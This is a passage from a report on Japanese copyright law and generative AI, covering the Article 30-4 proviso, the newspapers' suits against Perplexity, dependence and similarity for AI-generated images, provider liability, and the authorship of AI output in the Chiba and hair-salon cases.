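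Knowingly training on pirated copies has its main legal consequence only if the finished system produces infringing output. The developer is then more likely to be responsible for that output alongside the user. The risk is greater if the developer fine-tuned a model on a few pirated works, knew that infringing output was likely and failed to take available precautions.

A developer might instead download a pirated comics archive to train a general model that never reproduces any of the comics, so there would be no infringing output to hold the developer responsible for. A footnote records the opinion that the proviso is more likely to apply if the developer knew, or should have known, that the copies were pirated. If a court adopted that opinion, the training itself could be unlawful. The main text contains a stern instruction to developers but does not adopt the opinion, so creators have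 no clear right to stop them.

### The newspapers' suits against Perplexity

When Yabe wrote in April 2024, no Japanese news organisation had brought a case over Article 30-4. In August 2025 three of the country's largest newspapers sued Perplexity, an American company whose AI search service collects information from the web and summarises it to answer users' questions.

The Yomiuri Shimbun sued Perplexity first, alleging that the company had used more than 100,000 of its articles, according to The Star's *Yomiuri sues US AI startup over use of articles* (2025). The newspaper is seeking an injunction and about 2.1 billion yen. Nikkei and the Asahi Shimbun jointly sued in the Tokyo District Court on 26 August, seeking an injunction and 2.2 billion yen each. They allege that Perplexity has copied, stored and displayed their articles since at least June 2024, as MLex's *Japan's Nikkei, Asahi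 newspapers sue Perplexity AI for copyright infringement* (2025) reports. MediaPost's *Perplexity Sued By Japanese Publishers In Copyright Action* quotes their complaint of "continuous and large-scale freeloading on journalists' time and effort".

Nikkei and Asahi also accuse Perplexity of ignoring robots.txt and of damaging their credibility by attributing inaccurate summaries to them. Hogan Lovells' *Asahi Shimbun Co. v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* says the copyright claims cover reproduction, adaptation and public transmission, and lists the case as ongoing. Perplexity disputes the claims in both suits, according to two May 2026 entries in the OECD's AI incidents monitor, *Perplexity AI Faces Lawsuit in Japan Over Copyright Infringement* and *Japanese Newspapers Sue Perplexity AI for Unauthorized Article Use*. Neither entry mentions a judgment, but the monitor's summaries are AI-generated, so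 they are weak evidence of where the proceedings stand.

Yo Ota and Masaya Sasaki (2025), in *読売新聞・日経新聞・朝日新聞によるパープレキシティ提訴* ("The suits by Yomiuri, Nikkei and Asahi against Perplexity"), analyse the dispute mainly through Article 30-4. But the court may not reach the proviso, because the newspapers complain about a service that shows users material from their articles. If Perplexity copied the articles in order to output their expression, the copying fails Article 30-4's enjoyment test and the case depends on Article 47-5 instead.

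The proviso would matter if the court found that some of the copying had no enjoyment purpose, for example because Perplexity wanted only facts. The allegation about robots.txt would then raise the question of whether ignoring a block harms a future database market, which is the question the subcommittee left hardest to answer. The newspapers would need evidence that they sell, or plan to sell, databases for analysis. The published accounts describe claims over articles, and under the General Understanding, copyright in an article would not be enough to invoke the proviso on this ground.

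The court may also have to decide which country's law applies. The subcommittee thought Japanese law was more likely to apply if a developer collects works on a server in Japan, or if a service sends users in Japan output containing existing works. The newspapers may therefore find it easier to show that Japanese law covers the display of answers than that it covers any copying on servers abroad. As reported, neither suit concerns a model that imitates a creator's style or a developer that trained on pirated copies.

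Newspapers are helping to build the licensing market that the proviso would protect. *生成AI対策の連合体に朝日新聞が参加* ("Asahi Shimbun joins a coalition on generative AI"; Publidia newsletter, 24 November 2026) reports that Asahi has joined SPUR, an international group of news organisations. The Japan Newspaper Publishers & Editors Association joined as a supporting member in October. SPUR is developing ways to track how AI companies use articles, common technical standards, and a licensing framework. It does not negotiate licences or set prices for its members, so each newspaper must make its own deals.

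## AI output that resembles an existing work, and who owns AI output

Most people who use generative AI never train a model. They want to know whether they may publish an AI-generated picture and whether they can stop others from copying it. The agency said in June 2023 that when someone publishes the picture, the law treats it as if a person had drawn it without AI.

That rule is easy to apply when asking whether two pictures look alike but harder when asking whether one derives from the other, because the person who typed the prompt may never have seen the work that the output resembles.

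### The test for a drawing made by hand

Japanese courts find infringement only if the later work is similar to the earlier one and depends on it. For similarity, the General Understanding cites the Supreme Court's 2001 "Esashi Oiwake" ruling, under which two works are similar if people can directly perceive the essential features of the earlier work's expression in the later one. Sharing only ideas or uncreative details is not enough. Two drawings of a fox in a raincoat share an idea, but if the foxes also have the same face and the same pattern of patches on the coat, the drawings probably share expression.

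The subcommittee applied this test to AI output unchanged. According to Momii's deck of 13 October, creators had complained that courts sometimes demand a very close match. A footnote in the General Understanding records an opinion that, now that AI has made creation easy, courts should consider technical progress when they decide how far a work's essential features extend. The footnote does not specify whether this should widen or narrow protection.

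JPAA quotes a textbook that defines dependence as gaining access to another person's work and using it in one's own. A songwriter who writes an existing melody without having heard it does not infringe. Courts cannot inspect the songwriter's memory, so they infer dependence from other facts, such as whether the songwriter had an opportunity to hear the song and how similar the two melodies are.

When output is both similar to an existing work and dependent on it, the user needs the owner's permission or an exception. Generating a picture at home for one's own enjoyment is private copying, and a teacher may be able to rely on the exception for schools. The subcommittee thought Article 30-3, which covers the use of works while someone is considering whether to use them, might also allow a company's staff to generate such a picture internally. Each act needs its own justification, so posting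 a picture online may infringe even if generating it at home was lawful.

In October 2023 Momii advised users to check, before publishing, whether an exception covers their planned use and whether the output resembles an existing work. A user who finds a resemblance can drop the picture, ask the owner for permission or rework it into a completely different work. This is sensible advice if the user recognises the resemblance, but an image search that identifies a famous character may miss one from a picture book that sold 800 copies.

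Organisations have sometimes withdrawn AI-generated material without any ruling against them. In April 2024, the Japan Coast Guard stopped distributing a pamphlet with AI-made illustrations after many people suggested that the illustrations infringed copyright, according to the lawyer Nakano (2026) in *AIによるイラスト／キャラクター生成の著作権法上の問題点* ("Copyright problems in generating illustrations and characters with AI"). Nakano also cites a survey in which about 70% of respondents expected to use image generators more at work if there were no risk of infringement.

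### Three views on dependence

Evidence of dependence usually concerns what a person has seen, but a developer may have trained a generative AI model on a work that the user has never encountered. In *AIによるコンテンツ生成と依拠性* ("AI content generation and dependence"), Echi connects the scholarly debate to the opacity of the model's internal processing and asks whether dependence should mean something different for AI than for human creation.

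The seminar slides reported three opinions and did not choose between them:

- Output depends on a work if the developer used that work as training data.
- If output resembles the expression of a work in the training data, a court could presume dependence. The user would then have to prove that the work did not contribute to the output.
- A court should find dependence unless the output is an independent creation. This would take into account both what the user did and whether the system can output its training works unmodified.

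Treating training on a work as sufficient proof of dependence would help copyright owners most. It would also greatly weaken the requirement, since the output of a model trained on billions of images would count as dependent on all of them, and only similarity would separate lawful output from infringement. A rebuttable presumption of dependence is milder in theory, but few users could prove that one picture among billions made no contribution. Examining how the system works gives users a more realistic defence, although they would need technical information from the company that runs it.

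The agency's December 2023 paper still listed dependence among the open issues. The subcommittee answered the question three months later by distinguishing cases based on what the user knew and what the training data contained.

### A near-copy of an unfamiliar character

Suppose a café owner types "a fox in a raincoat holding a lantern" into an image generator. The result is almost identical to the hero of a picture book from a small publisher, including the face and the patches on the coat. She prints it on tote bags and sells them. The similarity is clear and no exception covers the sales, so dependence will decide the illustrator's claim.

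If the café owner knew the character, she depended on it and infringed. The subcommittee's clearest examples are a user who enters the existing picture itself or types a proper name such as the work's title. The café owner named nobody in her prompt, so the illustrator would need other evidence, such as that the owner had an opportunity to see the book, perhaps because the shop next door displayed it for months, and that the two foxes are extremely similar. A court could infer from this that the owner knew the character, even if she denies it.

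On 18 September 2026 Serai.jp, a website of the magazine publisher Shogakukan, apologised for an illustration that infringed copyright, as Umebayashi (2026) reports in *肖像画をChatGPTに読み込ませて出力→加工して納品* ("Portrait loaded into ChatGPT, output edited and delivered"). A freelance illustrator had put a portrait of the noblewoman Gōhime, on display at Okayama Castle, into ChatGPT without permission, then edited the result and delivered it. Under the General Understanding, entering a work to generate something similar can itself infringe, because the user has an enjoyment purpose and loses the protection of Article 30-4. Entering a picture for analysis without that purpose may be lawful.

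If the café owner had never seen the fox but the developer had trained the model on it, the subcommittee would normally presume dependence. It reasoned that the training gave objective access to the work. She may therefore infringe even though she typed a generic prompt and did not knowingly copy anything.

The user could rebut the presumption with evidence that the system does not output the creative expression of the works it was trained on. The subcommittee had in mind a filter that blocks such output, or a design that reasonably explains why the expression cannot reappear. Some participants disagreed, arguing that the developer has already trained the model on the work, so safeguards can show only that the user was not negligent.

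The defence has a practical weakness. A court considers dependence only if the two pictures are similar, and a near-copy of the fox is good evidence that the filter failed. The café owner would have to persuade the court that the safeguards worked and that something else caused the resemblance. This explanation is more plausible when the pictures share a few features than when they match in almost every detail.

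If the café owner did not know the fox and the developer had not trained on it, the resemblance is a coincidence and she does not infringe. She may have trouble proving this, because a very close resemblance by itself supports an inference of dependence. Her best reply is that the training data did not include the book, but probably only the developer knows whether it did. The subcommittee noted that she could ask the court to obtain the training data under the Copyright Act or the Code of Civil Procedure. If the developer's records are poor, or the developer is abroad and uncooperative, she may lose because of the inference.

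The subcommittee came closest to the opinion that favoured a presumption, but it allowed users to cite how the system works in their defence. Its answer also deals with most of a problem raised in 2017, when, according to the Intellectual Property Strategy Headquarters' slides, a government committee worried that infringers would escape liability by falsely claiming to have used AI. Under the presumption, that claim helps them little if the model they name was trained on the work they copied.

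### What the illustrator could obtain

The illustrator can get an injunction against an infringing café owner even if the owner was not at fault. A court could order the owner to stop selling the bags, stop generating the fox and destroy the copies she has. As with unlawful training, damages and criminal punishment depend on fault, so the owner faces neither if she did not know about the book and was not careless. She might still have to pay the illustrator the equivalent of a reasonable licence fee as unjust enrichment.

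These rules soften the presumption considerably. The café owner can lose on dependence because of a training set she has never seen, but a court will not treat her like a deliberate copier. Her position could change quickly, however, because courts assess fault separately for generating a picture and for using it. If the illustrator writes to her with a copy of the book and she then prints more bags, she can hardly claim she did not know about it.

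### When the developer or provider is liable

The user is normally the infringer, because the user generates the output. Japanese courts sometimes also hold a business responsible for an infringing act that its customer physically performs, and the subcommittee thought courts could hold companies that develop or provide generative AI responsible in the same way.

The risk to a company increases if its system frequently produces infringing material, or if the company knows that the system is likely to do so and takes no steps to prevent it. Effective safeguards reduce the risk, even if a user manages to obtain a near-copy by deliberately asking for one. A provider whose system returned the picture-book fox for many ordinary requests would therefore be in a much worse position than one whose customer obtained it only after repeated attempts to get around a filter.

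Participants suggested two other ways the company could be liable. In some cases, a court might decide that the company itself physically generates the picture, and its safeguards would then be no defence. The company might also be liable under the Civil Code for assisting the user's infringement, if it could foresee the infringement and failed to take steps it could have taken.

OpenAI holds that users are responsible when output infringes someone's rights. Nakano says this position became widely known in March 2025, when images in the style of Studio Ghibli were popular. Such a term may settle who is responsible between OpenAI and its customers, but an illustrator who never agreed to it can still sue the company. Nan Wu (2025), in *生成AIによる著作権侵害の一考察* ("A study of copyright infringement by generative AI"), considers these disclaimers alongside a Chinese case over AI-generated pictures of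 the superhero Ultraman. Wu argues that a provider should be responsible if it neglects its duty of care, and examines whether Japan, which has no rules like China's on generative AI, could respond in the same way under its existing law.

An order against a company could help the illustrator more than one against a single café. If a liable developer is likely to reuse the dataset, a court could require it to remove the picture book from the dataset. If further infringement is likely, a court could also require the company to refuse certain prompts or block output resembling the fox. Some participants warned that a copyright owner would struggle to specify such an order precisely. A person would understand "Do not generate this fox" well enough, but a filter needs a threshold for how similar another fox can be.

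### Pressing "generate" and using AI as a tool

If the fox had not resembled an existing character, the café owner might have wanted to stop a rival from printing it on mugs. To do that under copyright law, she would have to be the author of a copyrighted work, which the Act defines as a creative expression of thoughts or feelings.

In its seminar slides, the agency compared pressing a "create" button, with no instructions or only simple ones, to using a photocopier. The person has expressed nothing creatively, so the result is not a work. But if someone uses AI as a tool to express thoughts or feelings creatively, the result is a work and that person is its author. The agency required both "creative intent" and a "creative contribution", and said it would assess the whole generation process case by case.

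The principle that a person who uses a computer as a tool is the author was already three decades old when the 2023 seminar restated it. Momii's deck of 19 October refers to the November 1993 report on works made with computers when it explains this principle. In 2017 the government committee on new information goods left for later study how much a person must contribute, to be worked out through actual cases as the technology changed, and the 2023 seminar did not settle the question either.

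Copyright scholar Yoshiyuki Tamura's *生成AIをめぐる著作権法の課題* ("Copyright law issues surrounding generative AI", 2025) discusses a 1984 Kochi District Court case about long-tailed chickens. The court remarked that a breeder who produces a bird with a beautiful tail through crossbreeding and special care has not created a copyrighted work. The breeder may have worked hard and wanted exactly that kind of tail, but cannot control the result as a painter can. Someone who types a short prompt and waits has similarly little control over the output.

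In 2024 the subcommittee drew on rulings about joint authorship, in which a person who supplies only ideas does not become an author. It gave three factors for judging the user's contribution:

- **Instructions.** Detailed instructions that specify creative expression make authorship more likely. A very long prompt makes no difference if it contains only ideas.
- **Attempts.** The number of attempts does not count by itself. Authorship is possible if the user examines each result and revises the instructions in response.
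- **Selection.** Merely choosing one result from many does not count, although selection can be part of a wider activity that is creative.

A designer who generates 500 fox images from one sentence and keeps the best has worked hard but has not necessarily contributed any expression. A designer who goes through thirty rounds, specifying the curve of the ears, the arrangement of the patches and the angle at which the lantern lights the coat, has a much better claim to copyright. Thirty rounds of "make it sadder" would probably not be enough, because the model would still determine how the sadness looked.

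Creatively retouching a generated picture gives a person copyright only in what they added. Likewise, a novelist who uses one unprotected AI image in a book keeps the copyright in the text. Someone who licenses unprotected output as a copyrighted work may be liable for breach of contract, and deliberately deceiving a customer to obtain payment may be fraud.

### The Chiba images and the hair salon

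In November 2025, police in Chiba treated AI output as a copyrighted work. They referred a 27-year-old man to prosecutors on suspicion of copying AI-generated images for book covers, according to the OECD's *First Copyright Violation Case Involving AI-Generated Images in Japan* (2025). Another man had made the image with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2024, according to a news report quoted in Currier's *Japan Police Accuse Man of Unauthorized Use of AI-Generated Image* (2025).

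The police sent the case to prosecutors, who decide whether to bring charges, so the headline of Busby (2025), *Police indict man for allegedly copying AI-generated image without permission*, overstates what happened. The November 2025 accounts report nothing after the referral. The police conclusion shows that investigators were willing to apply the tool principle to an image generator, but it does not bind a court. If the suspect copied the image directly, similarity and dependence would be easy to prove, and the main dispute would be whether the other man had contributed enough to be the image's author.

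Tamura wrote in June 2025 that no Japanese case had been reported on whether AI output is a copyrighted work. A civil suit now raises that question. Sai, an Osaka company, makes pictures of hair models with ChatGPT and other systems and sells the pictures for 1,000 to 25,000 yen each. About 4,000 salons use them. Sai accuses a salon in Chiba Prefecture of altering one of its pictures with AI and posting the result online, and is seeking 26 million yen in damages and other relief. In September 2026, when the suit was still pending, Kansai TV described it as unprecedented.

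The salon's lawyer argues that the salon's AI-generated picture resembled Sai's by chance, and that Sai has no copyright in AI output anyway. Proof that the salon entered Sai's picture into a generator would defeat the claim of coincidence. Sai may find it harder to prove authorship. Sai's head, Masaya Katano, told Kansai TV that he begins with the purpose and mood of the picture, then specifies the model's age, origin and sex, and a hair colour such as pink. Most of these instructions are ideas, which copyright does not protect. Sai's claim would be stronger if it had records of how its staff corrected the hair and composition from one version to the next.

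If Sai fails to establish authorship, it could still argue that the salon unlawfully harmed its business. The General Understanding leaves room for such a claim over unprotected output, but cites a 2011 Supreme Court ruling that makes the claim difficult. Sai would have to show harm to a legally protected interest other than exclusive use of the picture.
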